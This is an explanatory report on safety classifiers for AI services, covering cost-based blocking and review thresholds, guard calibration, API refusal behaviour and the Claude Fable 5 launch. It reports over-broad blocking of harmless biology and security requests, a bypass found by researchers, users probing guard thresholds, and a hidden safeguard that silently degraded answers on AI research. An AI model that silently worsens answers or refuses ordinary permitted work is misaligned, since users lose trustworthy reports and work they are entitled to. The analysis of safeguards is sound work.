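| Below the loose threshold | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 | 0.02% |

If the operator blocks every request above the loose threshold, it blocks 10,790 requests, of which only 7.4% are harmful. If it blocks only those above the strict threshold, half of the 1,000 blocked requests are harmful, but another 500 harmful requests get through. It could also block requests above the strict threshold and send those between the two thresholds to human review. Reviewers would read 9,790 requests to find 300 harmful ones. At three minutes per request, that takes about 490 hours, or more than an hour and a half for each harmful request found.

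The share of harmful requests in each row depends on the base rate:

odds of harm = (harmful requests / harmless requests in all traffic) × (share of harmful requests in the row / share of harmless requests in the row)

Above the strict threshold, the odds that a request is harmful are 1/999 × 0.50/0.0005, or about 1 to 1. If only 100 in a million requests were harmful, the same guard and threshold would give odds of about 1 to 10, and 9% of blocks would be correct.

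### What each decision costs

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, m the cost of answering a harmful request, b the cost of blocking a harmless one and r the cost of a review. Assume for now that every review is a hold and that reviewers never make mistakes. The expected costs are

answer: p × m
block: (1 − p) × b
hold: r

Without reviewers, blocking costs less than answering when (1 − p)b is less than pm, which means

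p > b / (b + m)

With reviewers, a hold costs less than answering when p is above r/m, and less than blocking when p is below 1 − r/b. The operator should therefore escalate when

r/m < p < 1 − r/b

This review band exists only if the cost of a review, r, is less than mb/(m + b). That limit is the expected loss from either answering or blocking at the single threshold, where the two losses are equal. A review saves the most at that point, so if r exceeds the limit, review isn't worthwhile for any request.

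Suppose that m is 1,000, b is 10 and r is 2, in any unit. Without reviewers, the operator should block when p exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. With reviewers, it should answer below 0.2%, block above 80% and hold everything in between for review. The 1% threshold is low because the operator treats a harmful answer as 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. An operator that blocks only above 50% implicitly treats the two as equally bad.

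In statistics, leaving an item undecided is called the reject option. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace it to C. K. Chow's papers from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule is the special case in which both kinds of error have a loss of 1. If leaving an item undecided has a loss of c, the undecided band runs from a probability of c to 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability, because a classifier only has to place each item on the correct side of the two thresholds. If c is 0.2, for example, items with probabilities of 88% and 96% get the same decision.

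The table applies the example costs to the million requests.

| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Block above the strict threshold | 500 | 500 | 0 | 505,000 |
| Block above the loose threshold | 200 | 9,990 | 0 | 299,900 |
| Block above the strict threshold, hold the band below it | 200 | 500 | 9,790 | 224,580 |
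| Hold everything above the loose threshold | 200 | 0 | 10,790 | 221,580 |

Holding every flagged request for review costs the least. Only half of the requests above the strict threshold are harmful, below the 80% at which blocking costs less than review. Blocking these 1,000 requests costs 5,000 in wrongful blocks, while reviewing them costs 2,000. At these costs, the operator would need a stricter threshold for automatic blocking. It should also check what share of the requests just above the threshold are harmful, because that share is usually lower than the average for all requests above it.

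Holding a request takes up the reviewer's time and also delays the user. In the last row, 9,990 harmless users wait for an answer, and some will leave before they get it. If the wait raises r from 2 to 5, the upper limit of the band falls from 80% to 50%.

Operators rarely know these costs, an objection that *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises against cost-based methods. It adds that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. Its method instead chooses two points on the curve of recall against false-positive rate, while limiting how many items remain undecided. An operator may find this limit easier to set, because it knows how many hours of review it can pay for but probably can't say how much worse a harmful answer is than a wrongful block.

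### Reviewing after the answer

A review after the answer spares harmless users the wait, but it can prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents a share s, its expected cost is

r + (1 − s) × p × m

and the operator should use it when

r / (s × m) < p < (b − r) / (b + (1 − s) × m)

With the example costs and s at 30%, the band for review after the answer runs only from about 0.67% to 1.13%, compared with 0.2% to 80% for a hold. At a probability of 2%, for instance, a review after the answer costs 16 (2 for the review and 14 for the harm it fails to prevent), while a block costs 9.8. If reviews prevent less than about 20% of the harm, the band disappears, and the operator does better to either answer or block.

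The value of s depends on the kind of harm. A fraud that takes weeks may require many answers, so a reviewer who closes the account after the first one could prevent most of the damage. But a reviewer can't take back working instructions for a poison once someone has read them. For severe, irreversible harm, the operator needs a block or a hold. A later review can still help by stopping further requests from the same person.

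Probability thresholds are hard to check when the possible harm is catastrophic. If m were 1,000,000, the threshold for blocking without reviewers would be about 1 in 100,000. To check that a score corresponds to that probability, the operator would have to label 100,000 requests with that score to find one harmful case on average. It is more practical to choose a target recall and set the threshold to reach it, as OpenAI did for its biology classifier, and then count the harmless users affected.

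### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose reviewers approve a share e of harmful requests and reject a share f of harmless ones. A hold then costs

r + p × e × m + (1 − p) × f × b

and the band becomes

(r + fb) / ((1 − e)m + fb) < p < ((1 − f)b − r) / ((1 − f)b + em)

If reviewers miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly reject 5% of harmless ones, the lower limit of the review band barely changes, at about 0.28%, but the upper limit falls from 80% to about 6.8%. When a request has a 50% probability of being harmful, the expected loss is 5 for blocking it and about 52 for holding it, because reviewers approve some of the harmful requests.

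These errors also change which policy is cheapest for the million requests. Holding every flagged request now costs about 306,600, slightly more than blocking them all. The cheapest policy is now to block requests above the strict threshold and hold those in the band below it, which costs about 259,300. In this example, reviewers' mistakes are a stronger reason to block the highest-scoring requests automatically than the cost of reviewers' time is.

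Early research on the reject option assumed that people always decide correctly. According to Lykouris and Weng, more recent work on learning to defer drops this assumption. Researchers train a classifier together with a second component that decides when to ask a person. Training penalizes the classifier's errors on the items it keeps, the person's errors on the items it passes on, and each request for help. The system can therefore learn which items people judge better than it does, and these aren't necessarily the ones it is least certain about. For example, a reviewer without training in chemistry may do no better than the guard on a coded question about reagents, in which case escalating it would only add delay.

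### Limited reviewers and growing queues

The burden of a review also depends on how many requests are already waiting. If the million requests arrive every week, 14 reviewers reading for 35 hours each could just finish the 490 hours of review. The queue would still tend to grow, because flags arrive unevenly and reviewers can't recover the time they lose in quiet hours.

Waits rise sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. For one reviewer, with requests arriving at random and taking varying times to read, the standard formula is

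average hours from flag to decision = 1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each request can handle 20 an hour. If 18 arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to decision is half an hour. At 19 it is an hour, and at 19.8 it is five hours. A news event that causes a few percent more false flags can therefore turn a short delay into a very long one.

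Social networks were the first to face more content than human reviewers could read. Lykouris and Weng report that Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023. Even if each reviewer read 3,000 posts a month, they would cover less than 0.1% of the posts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Facebook used queueing theory and simulation to study how to run a review system.

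Lykouris and Weng say platforms typically remove posts that score above one fixed threshold, keep those below another and review the rest. They criticize fixed thresholds because the number of posts and the number of available reviewers change over time. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds the estimated loss from the extra delay, which rises with the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the algorithm's average loss, measured against an ideal plan with the same reviewers, grows at most with the square root of the time a post remains relevant. If all decisions are automatic or all are human, this loss can grow in direct proportion to that time.

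In the cost rule, a longer queue corresponds to a higher r. If r rises from 2 to 6, the review band narrows from 0.2%–80% to 0.6%–40%, and at 9.9 it disappears. So when reviewers are busy, an operator can answer more of the least suspicious requests and block more of the most suspicious ones. But the proof assumes that a post keeps causing harm while it stays online, so a late review still prevents some of the harm. A user may read a chatbot's answer only once, so delay does more damage when the review comes after the answer.

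When reviewers can't read everything in the band, they should start where a review saves most. With error-free holds, the saving is

the smaller of p × m and (1 − p) × b, minus r

With the example costs, a review saves 1 at a probability of 0.3%, 7.9 at 1%, 7 at 10% and 3 at 50%. Reviewing the highest-scoring requests first would therefore waste time on requests that the operator could block with little loss. However, if the operator never blocks automatically, those requests should come first, because without a review they would lead to harmful answers.

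The average harm of a group of requests doesn't always show whether a review is worthwhile. A group in which every request is mildly harmful can have the same average as one in which most are harmless and a few are very dangerous. A review helps more in the second group because the reviewer's findings can change the decision. Lykouris and Weng give this as another reason not to rely on two fixed thresholds.

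Reviewers' decisions also give a distorted picture of the guard because they cover only the requests it flags. In the example, 989,210 requests score below the loose threshold, and 200 of them are harmful. A reviewer sampling these requests at random would have to read nearly 5,000 on average to find a harmful one, which would take about 250 hours. Precision is much easier to check. Reviewing a sample of 200 blocked requests takes 10 hours and usually gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points of the true value. Lykouris and Weng reserve some review capacity for posts whose labels would improve later automatic decisions, even if reviewing the individual post wouldn't otherwise be worthwhile. An operator could likewise sample requests just below its threshold, where missed harm is probably more common than in the rest of the traffic.

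Some operators can't let people read flagged requests because they have promised customers that nobody will see the data. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a second model could identify the guard's mistakes instead. The second model receives the text and the guard's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. Each test used a dataset that the second model had not been trained on. The verdicts of one guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, were right 69% of the time on average, and the best checking model correctly classified them as right or wrong 83% of the time.

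The best checking models had to set aside between 48% and 62.5% of three guards' verdicts to keep errors among the accepted ones to 15%. If no person can read the requests involved, the operator still has to block them, answer them or pass them to another model. Only two of the 13 datasets consist of plain harmful requests, and many of the others test jailbreaks or injection, so the numbers could be quite different for requests with no injection pattern.

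### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability of harm, but a guard's score may not be one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested the calibration of nine guards. They grouped each guard's verdicts by confidence, which is the probability the guard gives to the verdict it chooses, and calculated the expected calibration error:

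ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |share correct − average confidence|)

If a guard is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 80% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 15 percentage points. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, at 14.4 points, and a guard called MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4. Many guards were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts, which their accuracy didn't justify. Under jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on requests but an ECE of 34.9 points, so a guard's verdicts can be accurate even when its probabilities are very poor.

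An overconfident guard can leave the band of scores sent to human review nearly empty. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to guards a little at a time. Most guards' scores often jumped from low to almost certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. An operator that reviews only scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would miss such a guard's high-confidence mistakes.

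Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, a guard that hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The table compares LLaDA-Guard with five other guards on the researchers' own tests. The last column shows how much more often each guard called the same safe answer unsafe when the answer followed a harmful request instead of a harmless one.

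| Guard | Average ECE, percentage points | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Extra "unsafe" verdicts after a harmful request, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8 | 12% | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 5% | 21 |
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 23% | 31 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 12.6 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7 | 7% | 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.8 | 20% | 42 |

The last column matters to an operator that sets separate thresholds for requests and answers, because a high score on an answer may partly reflect the guard's assessment of the request and so add less evidence than it seems to. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in older versions of Llama Guard, which classified a blank answer as unsafe more often when the request was harmful. NemoGuard largely avoids this problem by using a separate template for answers.

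Even a low ECE on a test set isn't enough to apply the cost rule. Lek and colleagues convert their score to a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. In real traffic, the operator has to correct for the base rate. The general formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a log-odds shift, is

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

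where π is the base rate in traffic and π₀ the base rate for which the score was calibrated. Suppose π₀ is 50% and π is 0.1%. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 9 in 999, so the probability of harm is only about 0.9%. The review band from 0.2% to 80% then corresponds to scores between about 0.67 and 0.9997. A small error in a score near 1 can therefore decide whether the operator blocks a request or sends it to a person.

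This correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested cases where this is true and cases where it isn't, using a general classifier that can leave items undecided. When requests outside the classifier's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision at the old thresholds was only 75%. Adjusting for the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the classifier then decided only 45.5% of items. When the relationship between inputs and correct labels changed, the adjustment couldn't help, and the classifier needed new labels. After a larger change of this kind, it left every item undecided.

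Other methods correct the scores without retraining the guard. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which the operator chooses using labeled examples. For example, a T of 2 lowers a score of 0.75 to about 0.63. This can reduce overconfidence, but it keeps requests in the same order, so it can't improve a threshold already set by its measured false-positive rate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it only lowered the first Llama Guard's average ECE on requests from 28.5 to 26.3 points.

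Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. It gives the guard an empty input and corrects for any bias toward "safe" or "unsafe". On requests, it helped most guards, usually only slightly, but it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.4 to 24.1 points. An operator should test any correction on its own traffic before relying on it.

Developers can also train the guard model to be better calibrated. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) started with a small version of Qwen3Guard and 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, such as a single request, a conversation or a log of an agent's actions. It compared the guard's confidence on one format with the probability the guard assigned to the correct label on the others. Training penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence, because the operator can escalate an uncertain case.

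Every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one of three unfamiliar kinds of input. Their own guard's ECE averaged 7.9 points with a calibration penalty and about 30 without it, while F1 was almost the same. With the penalty, the guard decided 73% to 78% of test cases automatically, compared with 34% to 42% without it. The penalty reduced the number of reviews, but the guard without it was more accurate on the cases it decided automatically. The penalty treats false confidence in "safe" and "unsafe" equally, while an operator with the example costs would want a much larger penalty for false confidence in "safe".

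An operator with enough reviewed requests can set the thresholds from its own traffic instead of the guard's stated probabilities. It can group requests by score and calculate what share of each group reviewers find harmful. A few hundred labels are enough for the upper threshold. The lower threshold will remain uncertain unless the operator labels many thousands of requests, because if 0.2% of requests are harmful, 1,000 contain only about two harmful ones.

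### Users who learn the threshold

The calculations so far assume that users don't change how they write. An immediate block shows a user that a wording failed, so a persistent user can keep rewording the request until one version gets through. If the guard catches 80% of attempts and its misses are independent, a user who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one request past it. As with a long harmful project, though, the guard will almost certainly flag at least one attempt.

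Repeated attempts weaken automatic blocking but give reviewers more evidence. A filter that checks each attempt separately doesn't use that evidence, but a reviewer who can read the account's earlier flags may recognize the pattern.

The threshold also becomes less useful if many users learn to soften their requests. Harmful requests then get lower scores, so a request at any given score below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than before. The base-rate correction can't fix this because the meaning of the score has changed. Karne found that lowering the threshold catches many of these requests with some guards but few with others.

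Pham and colleagues warn that attackers can study a guard to find where its verdict changes. This is easiest with a publicly available guard, which attackers can run privately as often as they like. Hiding the score from users slows the search but doesn't prevent it as long as they can see when a request is blocked. Reviewing a request after answering it gives the user no immediate signal, which helps when the harm develops slowly enough for a later decision to matter.

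### Middle labels, severity levels and detect-only modes

Guards don't always give operators a continuous score. An operator can treat Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as safe or unsafe, or handle it separately. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode because it performed best. In that mode, Qwen3Guard ranked harmful texts above harmless ones better on average than any other guard family, but several guards had a higher F1 at the standard threshold of 0.5. An operator could probably get much better results from the same model by choosing a different threshold.

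The middle label, "controversial", is not by itself a good reason to send a request to a reviewer. *GLiGuard* describes the label as a way to handle cases that depend on the policy. For instance, if a reviewer reads every question about money laundering sent to a bank's chatbot, they will face the same decision each time. The bank could settle that decision once in its written policy. Review is more useful when the policy is clear but the guard lacks the context to apply it.

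Some moderation services also return a severity level, which estimates how bad the content is and so is closer to m than to p in the cost rule. A request with a 5% chance of being a mild insult and one with a 5% chance of being a serious bomb plan have the same probability of harm, but the operator should handle them differently. If m is 10 for the insult, b is 10 and r is 2, a hold isn't worthwhile below a 20% probability of harm, so the operator should answer. For the bomb plan, with m at 1,000 or more, the operator should hold or block. A single severity threshold can't make this distinction unless the service also reports a confidence level.

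In detect-only mode, the guard records flags but doesn't act on them, as in Cloudflare's rule that only logs certain prompts and Anthropic's shadow deployment. This lets an operator test its thresholds on real traffic without refusing or delaying anyone. The number of flags shows how much work reviewers would have, but someone has to label a sample to find out how many flags are right. Harmful requests go through during the test unless another safeguard stops them. For the most dangerous subjects, an operator can keep its existing block while testing the new threshold in detect-only mode.

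## Blocking and its milder forms

When a request scores above the blocking threshold, the operator's software has to stop the answer and return something in its place. A person using a chatbot usually sees a short message, but many requests come from other programs, which need a response they can process automatically.

### What happens when a classifier blocks a request

Anthropic's classifiers can stop a request before the model starts its answer or partway through it. Either way, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the calling program receives HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. The response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. The request for help moving the proceeds of a fraud would probably fall under "general_harms", which covers policy areas without their own category. If the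 block comes before any output, the part of the response that normally holds the answer is empty. A program that checks only the status code would treat the block as a success and might show its user a blank reply.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that if the block comes partway through a response, the stream ends with the same stop reason. The developer is supposed to discard the partial text, although a user may already have read it. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refusal ends the agent's turn and the session goes idle, which could leave a long task half finished.

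Google hosts Claude on its cloud platform and adds a separate check for images that may show child sexual abuse. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this check covers only images in the request, not the model's output. A blocked request again returns status 200, with a field called "blockReason" that contains the code "PROHIBITED_CONTENT". If the program asked for a streamed answer, Google cancels the stream and sends the same code as an event. One of the two examples in the documentation has the code as "PROHIBTED_CONTENT", presumably a typo, and a developer who copied it into a program might never detect a block.

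The explanations also differ between platforms. In Anthropic's example, the explanation is that the request could enable cyber harm, while in the example from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, it refers to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to write software that depends on its wording. The category is more dependable. A refusal by the model itself can produce the same stop reason as a block, but Anthropic says the category identifies which classifier was responsible.

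The response includes the request's token count but not its text, so an operator that wants a person to review blocks later has to keep its own copy of the text. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. But customers can use its Opus 5 model under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which probably leaves Anthropic with much less to review after a block.

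### Arguments for and against blocking

A block works immediately, which matters most when a single answer could do serious harm. Only a block or a hold leaves the user with no answer, and a hold requires a reviewer on duty. Withholding the answer protects people only if the user can't easily get it elsewhere, such as from another public model. Otherwise, the block mainly inconveniences the user, although an operator may still not want to provide the answer itself.

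Automatic blocking also applies the same rule to everyone. A tired reviewer may approve a request that a colleague rejected that morning, and users can't talk a classifier into an exception the way they might persuade a person. However, the same rule blocks a hospital's security engineer along with an extortionist. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Since far more people study such substances than want to poison anyone, blocking the whole subject will mostly affect harmless users.

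Privacy is another advantage of blocking, because no person has to read the conversation. But an operator that never reads blocked requests can't tell how many blocks were wrong. It can ask users to report mistakes, as Anthropic does, but this misses users who give up or switch to a competitor without complaining.

Blocking can also make other people less safe by preventing defensive research. If a security team can't use a model to find a flaw in its own software, an attacker may find it first. Anthropic accepts the security community's long-standing view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. An operator can block only the most dangerous steps, such as turning a flaw into a working attack, but then its classifier has to distinguish those requests from permitted ones that often look similar.

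Finally, anyone testing the filter can learn from a visible block, and can learn slightly more if the block names a category. Anthropic tries to make such testing expensive by charging for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model produces any output. The charge applies to three categories: biology, development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 test requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $2,000, which might discourage a hobbyist but is unlikely to discourage a government or a large criminal group.

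Charging also makes some harmless users pay for an answer they don't receive. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, which suggests that its cyber classifiers still flag harmless requests more often.

An operator could also hide the intervention so that someone testing the filter can't tell which requests it caught. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5 for one category of requests.

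### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Fable 5 was Anthropic's first public model at this level of capability. Its new classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

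In the apps, this fallback was automatic, and users saw a notice naming the model that had answered. Programs that called the model directly received a refusal unless their developers had set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the two models.

A fallback reduces the harm of a false positive because a harmless user still gets an answer, often a good one. This lowers b in the cost rule, so the operator can act on weaker suspicion. The substitute model may still give harmful help, so Anthropic's approach depends on Opus 4.8 lacking the capabilities that made Fable 5 dangerous and having adequate safeguards of its own.

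Anthropic used this freedom to set its classifiers very broadly. It intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked the model "What is protein?" the day after the release and was downgraded to Opus. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer.

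Security researchers complained that the fallback also interrupted routine work. One practitioner told SecurityBrief that legitimate prompts that mentioned impact analysis or CVEs (public catalog entries for known software flaws) often triggered it. The practitioner said Anthropic had put the false-positive rate at about 5%, but that the rate in the team's own tests was significantly higher.

The two figures probably measure different things. Anthropic had said that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions include correct flags as well as false ones, and a session can contain many requests. The 95% figure also covers people who never ask about security, so a penetration tester, who is paid to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses, could trigger a fallback in most sessions without changing it much.

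Anthropic later mentioned the complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. Complaints about overly broad filters are good evidence of false positives but weak evidence of high recall. Better evidence is that nobody found a method that worked broadly against the safeguards in thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, governments and outside firms.

### The hidden limit on AI research

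Fable 5 handled a fourth category differently. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the 319-page system card described a safeguard against requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The model still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse and didn't tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

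Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break those terms.

AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening the same model for everyone else. Other critics worried that academics could no longer trust their tests of the model.

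Late on June 10, Anthropic apologized and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programs would receive a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand probing. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives. The company now considered choosing the invisible safeguard the wrong tradeoff.

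The original reasoning has some merit, since hiding the safeguard made misses less likely, at least until people learned to recognize a weakened answer. A user who can't see whether the filter has acted has to judge each answer's quality to find out, which is slow and uncertain. If users aren't adapting to the filter, it also doesn't need a wide margin around the requests it is meant to catch.

But it made each false positive much more harmful. A user who receives a refusal can reword the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a poor answer may rely on it, and could spend days looking for a mistake in their own code. The 0.03% estimate also understates the number of people affected, because users who know that some answers are deliberately poor have reason to doubt any disappointing answer.

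In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released models, similarly writes that he lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over restricted access. After the change, he could easily test whether the filter affected his work. He still wanted the best model without restrictions and argued that academics and nonprofit researchers should have access without the safeguards.

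Making the safeguard visible didn't address Howard's objection, which was about who may use the model for frontier research. It also didn't remove the false positives. A reader replied to Lambert that Fable 5 had flagged a question about why researchers hadn't done more to follow up a little-known 2012 paper. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the whole category.

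### What Anthropic changed later

Anthropic soon had to make one of the other filters stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

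Anthropic also tested whether blocking these answers had protected anything. Several less capable models, including two from other companies, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Still, if its tests are accurate, the stricter filter mostly blocks answers that people could get elsewhere, and it hinders programmers who mean no harm.

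The company defends such blocks as part of a "safety margin". It deliberately sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything very dangerous. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published a list, divided into four classes, of what the cyber classifiers are meant to block.

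| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software, moving stolen data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving from one computer to others in a network | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
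| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The hospital security engineer's work falls under several of these rows. Analyzing the ransomware that infected a computer is benign, but asking how it spreads through a network without setting off alarms comes close to two subjects Anthropic blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques and that security professionals routinely do high-risk work. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, so other safeguards have to handle the money-laundering request.

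Anthropic narrowed the filter for biology. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that the new classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

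The 85% drop in fallbacks shows how broad the launch filter was, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate. If 1,000 biology requests used to fall back, about 150 now would, and nobody can tell how many of those are dangerous without labels. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish recall before and after the change. It defends the original breadth by saying that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That choice seems reasonable for people who wanted the model for other work, but poor for biologists who paid for it before learning of the restriction.

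### How fallback works on later models

Anthropic now sets the fallback separately for each model and subject. The table shows what happens in its apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
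| Dual-use biology | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Falls back to an Opus model | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | May fall back to an Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

The differences reflect the models' capabilities. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks, so Anthropic lets it answer questions that Fable 5 isn't allowed to, and uses it as the substitute. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so its filter is stricter. A customer who moves to a newer model can therefore lose access to answers that the older one gave.

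The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the app's memory of earlier conversations, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. After a fallback, even one caused by a wrong flag, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, since the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

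Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather rephrase a question than get an answer from a model they didn't choose.

Programs get the fallback only if the developer requests it. The developer can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one according to the category. If a substitute also declines, the system tries the next, and if all of them decline, the program receives the last refusal. It also receives a refusal if the substitute is overloaded, so a sudden rise in flags can turn fallbacks into blocks. Anthropic's system keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered a conversation and sends later messages straight to that model. It stores a hash of the conversation (a kind of digital fingerprint) rather than the text.

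If a streamed answer is flagged partway through, the substitute model continues from the text already written, and the response marks where the models changed. Without streaming, Anthropic discards the partial answer and the substitute starts again, so the user never sees what the stronger model wrote before the flag. The response records the model and number of tokens for every attempt, so a developer can count how often users were downgraded. A high rate in one category would be a good reason to look at a sample of those requests.

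### A stricter model, a safer answer or a warning

In September 2025, ChatGPT was already routing messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a more cautious model, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*. OpenAI had introduced the idea as a safeguard for people in acute distress. Users also identified what seemed to be a separate model for requests that might be illegal.

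The router acted on one message at a time, so a false positive affected only one answer. As with Fable 5's hidden limit, ChatGPT didn't announce the switch, although it would tell users who asked. The router often sent harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's own personality to the stricter model, according to one user's technical review. Critics found this patronizing.

Routing makes false positives less harmful than refusing would, which matters a great deal for people in distress. Someone who writes about grief may feel rejected by a refusal, while a more cautious answer may still comfort them. But a change of tone during a personal conversation can also be upsetting, especially if the user doesn't know why it happened. People in distress whom the router doesn't detect continue with the ordinary model.

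A model can also give safe general information instead of refusing. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It trained the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its answer safe, whereas earlier training had focused on whether to comply with the request. If a user asks how ransomware spreads, such a model might explain the general stages of an attack and how to separate parts of a network, but leave out instructions for avoiding detection.

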